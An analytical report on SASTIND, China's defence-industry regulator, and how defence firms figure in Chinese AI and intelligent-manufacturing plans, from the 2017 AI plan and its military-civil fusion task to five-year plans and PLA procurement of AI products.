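# SASTIND and the Defence Industry in China's Plans for Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Manufacturing

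## What SASTIND does and how Chinese plans assign work

The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (国防科工局), or SASTIND, is the civilian agency that plans and regulates China's defence industry. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and covers the nuclear, space, aviation, shipbuilding, ordnance and military electronics sectors. Firms in these sectors build China's weapons, and they also have a place in the government's plans to promote artificial intelligence and automated production. To understand those plans, readers need to know who orders weapons, who oversees the firms that make them, and how much authority a "plan" or a set of "opinions" has.

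### From COSTIND to SASTIND

SASTIND's predecessor was the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND). According to the Congressional Research Service report *China*, the government reorganized COSTIND under the State Council, China's cabinet, in March 1998 to separate the producers of weapons from their buyers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA received its own purchasing body, the General Armament Department.

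Ten years later the government abolished COSTIND. According to Xinhua's *Highlights of institutional restructuring plan* (2008), the management of nuclear power went to a new energy bureau under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, and the rest of COSTIND's work went to the newly formed MIIT. SASTIND is the "state bureau" for the defence industry that the plan placed under MIIT.

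Most of COSTIND's staff and duties moved to SASTIND, but the new agency ranked lower. Francis and Puska (2010), in *Contemporary Chinese Defense Industry Reforms and Civil–Military Integration in Three Key Organizations*, point out that COSTIND and the General Armament Department had once been equals. After 2008 the department's equal was MIIT, and protocol put SASTIND's director level with a junior deputy. When new rules on licensing arms makers came out in May 2010, MIIT rather than SASTIND signed them alongside the department. Francis and Puska read the change partly as a victory for the military and partly as a sensible arrangement for a government that wanted closer links between arms makers and the civilian economy.

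### Money, licences and assets

According to China's State Council (2014), SASTIND's top priority is to supply the armed forces, and it also has a duty to stimulate manufacturing in general. In practice, the agency drafts policy and the five-year plan for the defence industry, issues regulations and inspects firms' compliance. In 2015 it set up a strategy committee under its director to advise the leadership on defence research over the next 20 to 30 years. *Keeping Up with the Jundui* (Cheung, 2019) reports that the committee included ten members of China's two national academies, as well as officials from other ministries and from PLA armament units.

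SASTIND also funds research. Cheung writes that most funding for defence research and development comes from parts of the central budget outside the official defence budget, especially SASTIND's allocation. The defence budget therefore leaves out much of China's spending on military technology. SASTIND distributes some of its research money through the Defense Basic Research Program, which is also open to civilian universities.

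Firms need a licence to develop or produce weapons on the official control list, and SASTIND shares power over licensing with the military and provincial offices. Under the *Measures for the Implementation of Weaponry Research and Production Licensing* (2010), SASTIND writes the licensing policy, draws up the list with the General Armament Department, and grants or revokes licences in the first of two categories. The armament department reviews applications with SASTIND and sends military representatives to the on-site checks. Provincial defence-industry offices examine applications in the second category and supervise the firms that hold those licences.

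A similar arrangement governs equipment. A firm needs SASTIND's approval to sell or lease out key machinery that it bought with state funds for weapons work. *国防科工局行政审批事项公开目录* (2014), the agency's public catalogue of its approval powers, requires SASTIND to consult the armament department, the finance ministry and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which have 15 working days to reply. If the sale would alter the capacity, structure or location of defence production, SASTIND must decide jointly with them.

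SASAC owns the defence conglomerates, the large state-owned groups that do most of China's weapons development and production. SASTIND regulates and funds them but does not hold their shares. Cheung counted ten such groups in the mid-2010s, and mergers have changed the number since. On 2 December 2026 SASAC announced that, with the State Council's approval, a new special chemicals group had joined the list of centrally owned enterprises. The announcement did not detail the group's business, assets or origins. The news report *中国第十家军工巨头成立有何重任 关键补位特种化工领域* (2026) calls it the country's tenth defence giant and highlights its position on SASAC's list.

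SASTIND's remaining duties are in nuclear energy and space. It handles international cooperation in both fields and works closely with the China National Space Administration and the China Atomic Energy Authority, with which it shares leaders. SASTIND's reach in space now extends to private business. On 1 July 2026, an organization under SASTIND published a membership list of 271 officially recognized launch companies, satellite makers, financial firms and others, according to Chang (2026) in *China unveils first official commercial space roster*.

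### Who runs the agency

A government announcement of 10 January 2025 named Shan Zhongde director of SASTIND and head of the space administration and the atomic energy agency, according to China in Space's *Shan Zhongde Becomes New Head of CNSA*. He had become SASTIND's Party secretary about two weeks earlier. On 1 December 2026, Yicai's *国家航天局局长单忠德：加快论证制定商业航天领域发展规划* still gave his titles as vice-minister of MIIT and head of the space administration, but did not mention the SASTIND post. He very probably still holds it, because he was appointed to all three posts at once.

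Shan is a manufacturing engineer. He earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering from Tsinghua University in 2002 and rose through a state academy for industrial machinery research, according to the South China Morning Post's *Head of leading Chinese defence university sanctioned by US promoted to vice-minister*. The Yicai item summarizes his article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, in which he calls for "AI + commercial space".

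In June 2026 the Party's anti-corruption commission began investigating Bian Zhigang, deputy head of both SASTIND and the space administration, for "serious violations of discipline and law". In *China targets face of international space cooperation in corruption crackdown*, Zhang (2026) places the case within a wider purge of the military sector.

### The military side

SASTIND is on the supply side. Demand comes from the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the armed forces. The CMC's Equipment Development Department manages weapons programmes and sets their requirements, while its Science and Technology Commission supports frontier research.

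Both took their present form in the military reform of 2015–16. Xi Jinping, who chairs the CMC, had headed a leading group on the reform since March 2014. By Cheung's account, the group held more than 800 forums and seminars with 690 military units before it approved a plan in July 2015. At the end of that year the CMC turned the General Armament Department into the Equipment Development Department and gave it "centralized unified management" of the military's armament system. The old department had also managed the ground forces' own weapons, and Cheung thinks this bias towards the army had hampered it as a manager for all the services. Responsibility for the ground forces' weapons went to a new army headquarters. The CMC also raised the old department's science and technology committee to a commission that reports directly to the CMC. Cheung sees the promotion as a sign that Xi was serious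 about advanced research, though he calls his early reading of the reform speculative.

The reform left SASTIND under MIIT but changed its military counterpart. Where documents from before 2016 name the General Armament Department as SASTIND's partner, the equivalent today is normally the Equipment Development Department.

The roles of buyer and supplier overlap. In 2010 both SASTIND and the armament department funded research, helped set up defence laboratories and decided which firms could enter the market. A laboratory with a defence title may therefore owe its status to the civilian agency, the military or both.

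### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion (军民融合, *junmin ronghe*) is the policy of moving technology, firms, facilities and standards both ways between the civilian and military sectors. Chinese leaders earlier used other phrases for much the same idea. According to Francis and Puska, the policy in the defence industry covers research with both civilian and military uses, shared laboratory equipment, civilian investment in defence firms, common technical standards, and the entry of civilian companies into weapons work, which Chinese writers call 民参军 and English-speaking analysts call "spin-on". Defence firms have also long done a large amount of civilian business. By Cheung's figures, it brought in about half of the defence industry's revenue in the mid-2010s, and the share could reach 80 to 90 per cent in ordnance and nuclear work.

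The Xi government made military-civil fusion a national strategy in the mid-2010s and in 2017 set up a Party body, the Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, to direct it. The commission ranks far above SASTIND. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes it as one of three bodies at the top of the system. It oversees technology with both civilian and military uses, a CMC group known by the number 995 is responsible for defence science, and the Central Science and Technology Commission, set up in 2023, deals mainly with civilian research of strategic importance. In 2023 Xi also put forward the formula "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities", which Cheung takes to be a larger undertaking than fusion. Very little is public about how it works.

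American law uses the term "military-civil fusion" in its own sense. A US government list in the Federal Register of June 2026 classes the aviation conglomerate AVIC as a "military-civil fusion contributor" because of its affiliation with SASAC and SASTIND. This classification describes AVIC's place in the state and does not establish that any particular technology passed from civilian to military hands.

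### How a plan becomes work

Chinese planning documents come under several titles, and each title gives a rough idea of a document's function.

| Title | Usual issuer | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations (条例) | State Council, with the CMC on military matters | Binding law |
| Outline or plan (纲要, 规划) | Party centre, State Council or a ministry | Goals and tasks for a period of years |
| Opinions (意见) | Any level of Party or government | Policy direction on one subject |
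| Implementation opinions (实施意见) | Usually a lower body | How that body will carry out a higher document |
| Measures, implementing rules (办法, 细则) | Ministries and agencies | Procedures |

A policy document's rank depends more on its issuer than on its title. A document from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, or from the State Council alone, outranks one from a ministry, whether it is called a plan or opinions. The document number shows the issuer, and "Guofa", as on the State Council's 2017 AI plan, marks a document of the State Council itself. The State Council formally issues such a plan as an attachment to a notice, in which it instructs ministries and provinces to carry out the plan. A plan binds officials through the hierarchy, through budgets and through their superiors' judgement of their work, but it is not a statute, so a company does not break the law by missing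 a target in it.

Agencies bargain over the drafting of top-level plans. Cheung writes that the Central Science and Technology Commission now oversees the drafting of major science plans and manages the competing ministries, while the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) does the detailed work. The Politburo Standing Committee then approves the text. A finished plan commonly names a lead ministry for the whole plan or for each task, with others in support, and those bodies then write more specific documents.

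The policy of opening the arms market to private firms was passed down the ranks through a series of documents. COSTIND first issued guiding opinions. Its *Guide to the Participation of the Non-Publicly Owned Sector in National Defense* (2007) then instructed the provincial defence-industry offices on each permit that a private company had to obtain. China's Ministry of National Defense's *Defense Technology* (2009) records that the State Council and the CMC put the licensing system into joint regulations in March 2008. The 2010 measures followed, and a company owner who wanted a contract needed them far more than the guiding opinions.

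MIIT and SASTIND can also divide authority within a single scheme. Under SASTIND's 2010 implementing rules for the national defence science awards (*国防科学技术奖励办法实施细则*), MIIT confers up to about 800 prizes a year, while SASTIND organizes the judging and sets each applicant body's quota.

The provincial offices take guidance from both SASTIND and local economic managers, because since 2008 the provinces have moved them into their civilian economic departments. Much of the offices' work is routine. Beijing has a support centre for this work, 北京市国防科技工业事务中心, whose staff help with licence reviews, secrecy vetting, safety inspections and the assessment of projects with both civilian and military uses. The centre's published budget, *2026年度单位预算信息公开*, shows income of about 6.6 million yuan for 2026.

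Firms and institutes often compete for tasks. MIIT's *2025 Annual List of High Technology Achievement Industrialization Pilot Projects* (2026) is a civilian example. Organizations applied, local authorities recommended the best candidates and experts reviewed them. MIIT then chose 108 organizations to bring 67 research results to market within two years, and required improved work plans by the end of February 2026. In an introductory note, the translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology point out that the state controls the vast majority of these organizations, and infer that the government hesitates to trust private firms with strategic technology. It is also possible that state institutes did most of the original work, since the results came out of a state research programme.

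Defence plans follow the same route, but most of their text is unpublished. Chinese law treats secrets of national defence construction as state secrets, and a full plan for the defence industry would presumably set out weapons programmes, production capacity and funding. The public usually sees only a speech, a news item or a list of broad tasks. Outsiders can learn what the planners want to emphasize from these, but seldom which factory received which order or whether it delivered.

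### Intelligentization in weapons and in factories

Chinese planners describe modernization as a series of stages. For the armed forces, these are mechanization, informatization (the spread of sensors, networks and computers), then intelligentization (智能化), in which AI becomes part of the systems. In industry, intelligentization similarly follows digitization and networking. The defence ministry's 2009 text belongs to the informatization stage. It describes the "informationization" of weapons design, with digital simulation and test rigs that connect real components to a simulated environment.

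Both series use the same word, but it can refer to different things. An intelligentized weapon carries AI or depends on it, such as a drone that recognizes targets. An intelligentized factory uses AI in production, for example to schedule work, inspect parts or adjust a machine tool as it wears. Either can exist without the other, since such a factory may make ordinary artillery shells and workers may assemble an autonomous drone with hand tools. The military sets requirements for the weapons through the CMC's organs, while MIIT and SASTIND set most of the policy for the factories. The conglomerates do both kinds of work, so when an official calls for the "intelligentization" of the defence industry, readers can tell whether this means weapons or factories only from the tasks listed under that heading.

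## The 2017 AI plan and its military-civil fusion provisions

China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (document No. 35 of 2017) on 8 July 2017 and published the text on 20 July. The usual English version is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and aims for Chinese AI as a whole to reach the world's leading level by 2030. Most of the text concerns civilian matters such as basic research, industry, hospitals, courts and traffic. Defence comes up in nine places, eight of them a sentence or less. The other is a short task on military-civil fusion, numbered III(4).

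### Defence in the general provisions

The plan mentions defence most prominently in its opening statement of policy, where the State Council makes the "deep integration" of AI with the economy, society and national defence the plan's main line. The State Council repeats the idea in two later sentences, saying that AI should raise the country's defence strength and that the plan's tasks should bring more intelligent technology into defence as well as the economy. These statements give defence a high standing but assign no work.

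Military-civil fusion first appears among the plan's four basic principles, under "open source and openness". The principle calls for research results to move both ways between the military and civilian sectors, and for the two to build and share resources for innovation. The same paragraph encourages Chinese participation in AI research worldwide. The plan does not explain how open sharing fits with the secrecy of defence work.

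The plan's goals for 2020 do not mention defence. The plan calls for AI to be widely used in manufacturing, medicine, cities, farming and "national defence construction" by 2025, and for its use in defence to be much broader and deeper by 2030. It also aims for the core AI industry to be worth more than 400 billion yuan in 2025 and more than 1 trillion in 2030. It sets no figure for defence, so an official could count almost any level of military use as success.

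The provision on shared research platforms comes closest to a working rule. The plan calls for five kinds of platform: open-source software and hardware, collective intelligence, systems that combine human and machine intelligence, autonomous unmanned systems, and data and safety testing. All five must promote joint military and civilian use, in line with the fusion policy and "relevant regulations". The State Council does not identify those regulations, although they would determine what the armed forces could ask of a platform that a private company runs.

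The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) named the first four company platforms on 15 November 2017. USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan* lists them as Baidu's for self-driving vehicles, Alibaba's for smart cities, Tencent's for medical images and iFlytek's for speech. All four are in civilian fields, and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that the companies had begun the work before the government adopted it.

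The remaining short mention is in the task on infrastructure, under which networks, data centres and supercomputers should meet the needs of national defence as well as those of the economy and society.

### Task III(4), clause by clause

Task III(4) is a single paragraph of five sentences, whereas the tasks on the economy and on society run to several pages with numbered sub-tasks. None of its clauses sets a target, a deadline or a budget, or names a responsible body. The verbs are mild: promote, guide, encourage, strengthen. But the clauses differ in how far they extend into military affairs and in what they would take to carry out.

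The task first calls for research on basic theory and common technologies to serve both the military and civilian sectors from the start, and for a regular channel of communication and coordination among research institutes, universities, companies and "military-industry units" (军工单位). These units include the defence conglomerates and their institutes, so the clause applies directly to the industry that SASTIND regulates. It does not specify who convenes the parties, how often they meet or whether they can make decisions.

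The plan says AI should give strong support to command decisions, wargaming and defence equipment, and that AI results from defence research should find civilian uses. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) explains why command and wargaming appealed to the PLA. Its Joint Staff Department had already called for AI in operational command and planning. The PLA also lacks combat experience and has struggled to make its training realistic, which makes simulation attractive. The plan names no body responsible for these military uses because the State Council, which issued it without the CMC, does not command the armed forces. The State Council could ask civilian researchers to support a command system but could not order the PLA to adopt one.

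The clause on spin-on encourages strong research teams from the civilian sector to join major AI projects in defence, so that AI technologies of all kinds quickly enter defence innovation. The Chinese term for the civilian sector here, 民口, covers both private and state-owned organizations outside the defence system, including state universities. The clause does not name a project, reserve money for newcomers, or change the licensing and secrecy rules that civilian suppliers have to satisfy.

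The last sentence calls for a system of common military and civilian standards for AI, and for joint planning and opening of research platforms and bases. The State Council set no numerical target for either, though officials could have measured progress fairly easily by counting common standards or laboratories open to outsiders.

### The bodies in charge

Part VI of the plan assigns responsibility for the plan as a whole. The national leading small group for reform of the science and technology system, a high-level committee that coordinates ministries, has overall charge and reviews major tasks and policies. MOST runs the plan's major research project with other departments and houses an office that promotes the plan from day to day. An advisory committee studies strategic questions. Part VI also requires officials to break the plan down into tasks with responsible units and schedules,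 and to assess progress each year. Any specific order under III(4) would be in the later documents that set out these tasks.

According to New America, the State Council set up the promotion office in September 2017, with MOST in the lead and 15 other agencies taking part. USITO also counts fifteen ministries and departments. New America reports that three PLA organizations were members, which gave the military a direct say in a plan that the civilian government had issued alone. Neither source lists all the members, so it is unclear whether SASTIND was one.

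The advisory committee had 27 members, most of them academics and five from industry, according to *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). New America's list of names and posts includes a PLA specialist in civil-military integration, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology and the head of an electronics academy who worked on defence electronics. The list shows no member with a post at SASTIND.

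The Party's fusion commission and the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission (CMC), both outside this structure, also led military-civil fusion. Kania also lists a new CMC committee for guiding military research. Officials responsible for section III(4) thus answered to more bodies than the plan mentions.

### What SASTIND's absence shows

SASTIND's Chinese name, 国防科工局, does not appear in the plan. This is weak evidence that the agency had no part in it, because MOST is the only ministry named. The plan also omits SASTIND's own parent, MIIT, along with the finance ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission. Yet MIIT had a large part in the work. In December 2017 it issued an action plan for the AI industry, covering 2018 to 2020, expressly to carry out the State Council's plan. SASTIND could also have had a large part without being named.

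The plan's covering notice is addressed to the provinces, the ministries and the agencies directly under the State Council, so SASTIND would presumably have received its instructions through MIIT. An order to develop AI for a particular weapon would very probably be secret in any case. The public text would therefore omit SASTIND whether the agency had a major role or none.

The omission shows only that the State Council did not publicly give SASTIND a leading role in AI like the one it gave MOST, and that outsiders cannot use any task in the plan to judge the agency. Later in 2017, the government issued separate guidelines on military-civil fusion in the defence industry.

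### Where the research money went

Two calls for AI projects from China's Ministry of Science and Technology have no heading for defence, despite the defence language in the 2017 plan. *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南* (2020) offered about 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks, and *2021年度项目申报指南* (2021) offered 534 million for 21, an average of about 25 million yuan a task in each year. Both calls group the tasks under headings such as basic theory, chips, software, economic uses and social governance.

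Both calls also state the project's main line in words close to those of the 2017 plan. But AI is now to integrate deeply with "the economy and society", and the phrase no longer includes national defence. This is most likely because defence research gets its money through other channels, such as SASTIND's own programmes and those of the CMC, where calls are often closed. Alternatively, MOST may have regarded defence as another body's responsibility.

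The civilian money may still have helped the military. One of the project's five research directions is autonomous intelligent systems, and the 2017 plan includes drone control in that field. The published headings do not show who later used the results.

### The special plan and Tianjin

In August 2017, MOST and the CMC's Science and Technology Commission issued a special plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology, covering 2016 to 2020. The special plan appeared a month after the AI plan but was not written to carry it out. In CSET's translation, the preamble lists six parent documents, including the national five-year plan, the innovation strategy and the outline plan for the armed forces. Neither the AI plan nor the five-year plan for the defence industry is among them.

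The special plan is useful mainly for its frank account of how fusion was going. It attributes the BeiDou navigation satellites, the Tianhe-2 supercomputer and the lunar programme, all large state projects, to joint military and civilian work. It also reports poor coordination between departments, weak incentives, unclear criteria for transferring results and blocked channels between the two sectors. Task III(4) calls for regular contact and two-way transfer as though officials needed only to promote them, but the government's own specialists thought the mechanisms for both were still largely missing.

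Tianjin, a port city with the rank of a province, had an action plan for military-civil fusion in "intelligent technologies" that ran from 2018 to 2020. It cites both the AI plan and the special plan as sources. According to CSET, which published a summary in English, it is among the most detailed of the many local fusion plans.

Tianjin turned several of the national clauses into projects. To meet the clause on regular contact, the city planned to work more closely with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences on drones and intelligent operating systems. To help civilian firms enter defence work, it planned a platform, due by 2020, on which local companies could bid for PLA research and production contracts. It also proposed to open defence laboratories and major military-industry facilities to private companies "in an orderly way". The plan's long list of technologies mixes civilian and military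 uses. Research on brain-computer interfaces, for example, was to lead to wheelchairs for disabled people and to brain-controlled automatic sniper rifles.

The platform was to serve all six industries that SASTIND regulates, but CSET's summary lists only MOST and the CMC's Science and Technology Commission as guiding it. SASTIND's omission here is more significant than its omission from the national plan, because Tianjin's drafters named the supervisors of a particular project. It is still not conclusive, since the full text may mention SASTIND even though the summary does not.

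CSET says the plan does not explain how the city would fund its objectives. The financing section mentions central subsidies, a local industry fund and corporate bonds, but CSET's summary gives no sums. CSET also describes the arrangements for reviewing progress as thin, so the plan is good evidence of the city's aims but not of what it built.

### Did civilian suppliers enter?

The best public evidence on results comes from the PLA's purchasing. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices by keyword search, used language models to sort them and extract details, and checked a sample by hand. Their "AI-related" category is broad and includes drones, simulators, data systems and logistics as well as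 vision and language models.

In all, 3,789 organizations appeared as bidders and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers examined the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts under its parent company if the subsidiary disclosed who its parent was. They sorted these winners into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

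| Type of supplier | Organizations | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but received only about a quarter of the disclosed money because the large contracts went to state firms. China Electronics Technology Group, the military electronics conglomerate, led the state firms with 90 contracts. Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties.

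Civilian universities, the closest match to the research teams in task III(4), also won contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Research institutions other than the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the seven main defence universities won more than 200 in total.

Some nontraditional vendors have ties to established companies or the state. The most successful, with 20 contracts, was iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary of the company behind the national speech platform. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete military drone, the TB-001, one of the first known cases of a non-state supplier doing so. Its founder had been a deputy director at an aircraft design institute of the state-owned conglomerate AVIC, and two provincial-level governments were early investors. McFaul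 and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden links to the state.

The sample also contains only published notices, so it misses classified purchases and cannot represent the PLA's AI buying as a whole. Over a quarter of the notices give no value, and the rest add up to $535.5 million, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. A batch of notices from the first four months of 2023 is missing. Each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the true success rates of bidders are unknown. The recorded rates, 61 per cent for nontraditional vendors and 63 per cent for state firms, are therefore weak evidence of fair competition. Major weapons programmes also remain largely closed to nontraditional vendors.

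The main difficulty in judging the 2017 plan is that the data begin in 2023. They show that civilian suppliers were winning work by then, but without figures from before 2017 they cannot show an increase since the plan. McFaul and colleagues count 73 nontraditional vendors founded between 2015 and 2017, many of which must have existed before the State Council issued the plan. They leave open whether fusion policy caused civilian suppliers to win this work. China's private technology sector grew enormously over the same years, and the PLA might have turned to it without any plan.

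### The "AI Plus" opinions of 2025

In August 2025 the State Council issued another broad AI policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The "AI Plus" opinions cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. They contain no provision on defence, the armed forces or military-civil fusion. The closest they come is a phrase about using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security", in a paragraph on public safety that also covers disaster relief and policing. The National Development and Reform Commission, rather than MOST, coordinates the work.

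The government still appears to be pursuing military AI. McFaul and colleagues observe that Beijing has used the term "military-civil fusion" less in public in recent years, for reasons that are unclear, but that its aims for the defence sector have not changed. Published award notices for the PLA's AI purchases rose from 1,039 in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, shortly before the opinions came out. The opinions also do not withdraw the 2017 plan, which aims for much broader and deeper use of AI in defence by 2030.

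## Five-year plans for defence science and industry

China has two kinds of five-year plan that affect the defence industry. The national outline covers the whole economy and society, and the government publishes it after the National People's Congress adopts it. A separate plan covers defence science, technology and industry over the same five years. Outsiders know the defence plan mainly from official summaries, and the best account covers the 2016–20 plan.

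The national outline has only a short part on defence, and much of the arms makers' work comes under other headings. In March 2016 SASTIND's magazine, 国防科技工业 (2016), listed 40 major projects from the draft outline for 2016–20 that were relevant to the industry. They include aircraft engines, heavy rockets, advanced machine tools and nuclear power stations. One item covers industrial, service, surgical and military robots, together with the commercial use of AI. The draft also had a part on coordinating economic development with defence, with military-civil fusion as the main strategy.

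### Six tasks for 2016–20

By Cheung's account, the defence-industry plan for 2016–20 set six tasks:

- "leapfrog" development of weapons and equipment
- stronger innovation in core technologies
- better quality and efficiency
- a better industrial structure and more military-civil fusion
- faster growth in arms exports
- support for the country's economic and social development

These headings include no budgets, named weapons or numerical targets. None mentions AI or automated factories, though a programme to modernize production would fit under the one on quality and efficiency.

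According to Cheung, the main change from the previous plan was where new technology would come from. Under Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor, the government had favoured importing foreign technology, digesting and assimilating it, and then improving on it. Naval shipyards relied heavily on Russian technology until the mid-2000s, but by the 2010s they were building surface ships to wholly Chinese designs. This method depends on foreign suppliers being willing to sell, and Xi has argued that China often can no longer buy core technologies abroad and has to invent its own. The plan for 2016–20 therefore gave more weight to original innovation, as well as to high-technology weapons and fusion.

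The industry's pricing rules worked against this aim. The PLA paid contractors their costs plus 5 per cent. A firm that built a radar for 100 million yuan would earn 5 million, but only 4 million if its engineers found a way to build it for 80 million. The small margin also discouraged firms from investing in new technology. The military announced wider trials of other pricing methods in 2014, but Cheung expected fierce opposition from the industry. Major weapons contracts usually went to a single supplier without competition.

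SASTIND worked on a different obstacle, the legal status of the conglomerates' research institutes. These are public institutions rather than companies, so their parent groups cannot list them on a stock exchange. They can be very profitable. China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation's 28 institutes reportedly earned 30 per cent of its profits in 2014. SASTIND drafted 31 policies, covering matters such as staffing, pay, welfare and secrecy, to support the institutes' restructuring. Officials planned to sort the institutes into three categories with different forms of ownership.

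The conglomerates' published numerical targets for these years were financial and did not require them to invent anything. According to the February 2016 issue of 国防科技工业 (2016), China Shipbuilding Industry aimed to double in size and quadruple its profits by 2020. The missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry wanted revenue and profit to grow by 12 per cent in 2016, and China Electronics Technology Group aimed for about 20 per cent.

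### Two dates for one plan

Cheung writes that the government issued the plan at the beginning of 2016. But according to CGTN's *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development*, a Xinhua report, the Party's military-civil fusion commission adopted the 2016–20 plan for defence science, technology and industry at a meeting on 22 September 2017, more than a third of the way through the period. China Policy's *promoting civil–military collaboration* lists the plan among four texts that the commission passed that day.

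The two dates probably refer to different events. Cheung's source for the six tasks is a government report of 9 January 2016 on the defence industry's annual work conference. Officials use these meetings to announce priorities, as they did the following month for civilian suppliers of military parts and materials. In January 2016 the draft national outline had not yet gone to the National People's Congress, and the fusion commission did not exist. Most likely, officials announced the tasks at the conference, the industry started work on them, and the new commission formally approved the plan the following year. The commission may also have revised a plan that was already complete. Cheung also mentions the September 2017 meeting but does not explain how its decisions relate to the early 2016 plan.

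The conglomerates' own plans do not settle the matter. In early 2016 China State Shipbuilding was still preparing its plan, while China Shipbuilding Industry was refining and implementing its own. Either way, firms knew the six tasks from January 2016, but the plan had the commission's authority for little more than the last three years of the period.

### SASTIND's opinion on collaborative innovation

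In 2016 SASTIND issued an opinion on collaborative innovation in the defence industry. Singh (2026), in *China's Military–Civil Fusion Innovation Ecosystem and Implications for India*, says it called for national defence laboratories and innovation centres, where military organizations, research institutes and technology companies would work together. SASTIND itself was responsible for most of this work.

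SASTIND's opinion probably did not single out AI. Singh, writing about military AI, lists intelligent unmanned systems and brain-inspired intelligence among the priorities of the 2017 special plan for fusion in science and technology. He names no particular technology in SASTIND's opinion, though he gives it only one sentence. Cheung also lists AI among the fields in the special plan but does not mention it when he describes SASTIND's call for laboratories and innovation centres.

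SASTIND also issued a yearly action plan on military-civil fusion. According to Cheung, SASTIND promised in the 2016 plan to draw up a further plan for integrated circuits with both civilian and military uses. Almost all modern weapons need such chips, not only those that use AI.

### The guidelines of December 2017

On 4 December 2017 the General Office of the State Council published guidelines on military-civil fusion in the defence industry (document No. 91 of 2017). They are very probably the public version of one of the four texts from the September meeting, since China Policy gives that text almost the same title.

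*More military technologies targeted for civilian sector to boost economy* (Hu, 2017) counts seven key tasks in the guidelines. According to the State Council of China (2017), the government would require fewer permits for weapons production and make it simpler for firms to enter and leave the market. The military and civilian sectors would share laboratories, test facilities and standards. Xinhua's *China to allow more private capital in military industry* (2017) quotes the principle of "being led by the state and operated by the market". Private investors could buy more shares in military enterprises, and Yicai Global's *State Council Calls for Private Investment to Help Defense Companies Carry Out* reports that their money was meant to help defence firms convert into joint-stock companies.

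Several of these tasks fell within SASTIND's existing powers. The agency would have to work on any cut in weapons permits, for example. Shi Haiming of the National University of Defense Technology told Hu that officials would replace approval before entry with checks afterwards, except for strategic weapons. This would leave SASTIND with fewer applications to examine but more firms to supervise. The guidelines also cover preparations for nuclear emergencies, which SASTIND handles. In January 2016 its director had presented China's first white paper on the subject, which included plans for a national rescue team of 320 people.

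SASTIND's chief engineer, Long Hongshan, spoke about the policy at a news conference that week. He encouraged military companies to work with local governments on new high-technology industries, and said that 70 per cent of their products were already civilian. Cheung puts the civilian share at about half of revenue in the mid-2010s. Hu's report does not give the basis for Long's figure, so the two may measure different things.

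The guidelines also promote the civilian use of military inventions, which had been slow. Jiang Luming of the PLA's National Defense University said in October 2016 that about 290,000 defence intellectual property rights were unused. Hu Hao, a chief designer in the lunar programme, explained some of the reasons to SASTIND's magazine earlier that year. An institute rather than an individual often owned the patent, so it was unclear who should transfer it. Researchers had neither the time nor the intermediaries to find buyers, and there were no clear rules for declassifying secret projects.

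The guidelines' key fields are space, cyberspace and the ocean, not AI. The examples include space nuclear facilities, heavy rockets, network security and deep-sea exploration. Hu's account of the seven tasks also contains nothing on AI or intelligent manufacturing. In September, the fusion commission had called for related technologies, including cloud computing, big data and networked devices, but for use in military logistics rather than in weapons or arms factories.

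### The outline for 2021–25

The national outline for 2021–25 calls for the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization in the armed forces, so the PLA was to pursue all three at once rather than complete one before starting the next. It also calls for faster development of intelligentized weapons and, for the defence industry, a better distribution of capacity and faster progress on common standards. These provisions clearly call for the industry to supply weapons with AI in them, but they do not call for it to use AI in its own factories.

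The outline also covers a wider range of technologies for military-civil fusion than the 2017 guidelines. Singh, citing testimony by Kania (2023), lists maritime systems, aerospace, cyberspace, biotechnology and AI. AI had thus moved from a specialized science plan into the fusion provisions of the country's main planning document.

SASTIND's instructions to the conglomerates about it are much harder to establish. Singh's account of this period relies on the national outline and does not describe a defence-industry plan. The outline mentions the industry in a few phrases and contains nothing as specific to it as the six tasks that Cheung reports for 2016–20.

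### The outline for 2026–30

The government published the next outline in March 2026. Liao, in *China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*, translates one of its objectives as "the centenary goal of military building will be achieved on schedule". The PLA's centenary falls in 2027, early in the plan period.

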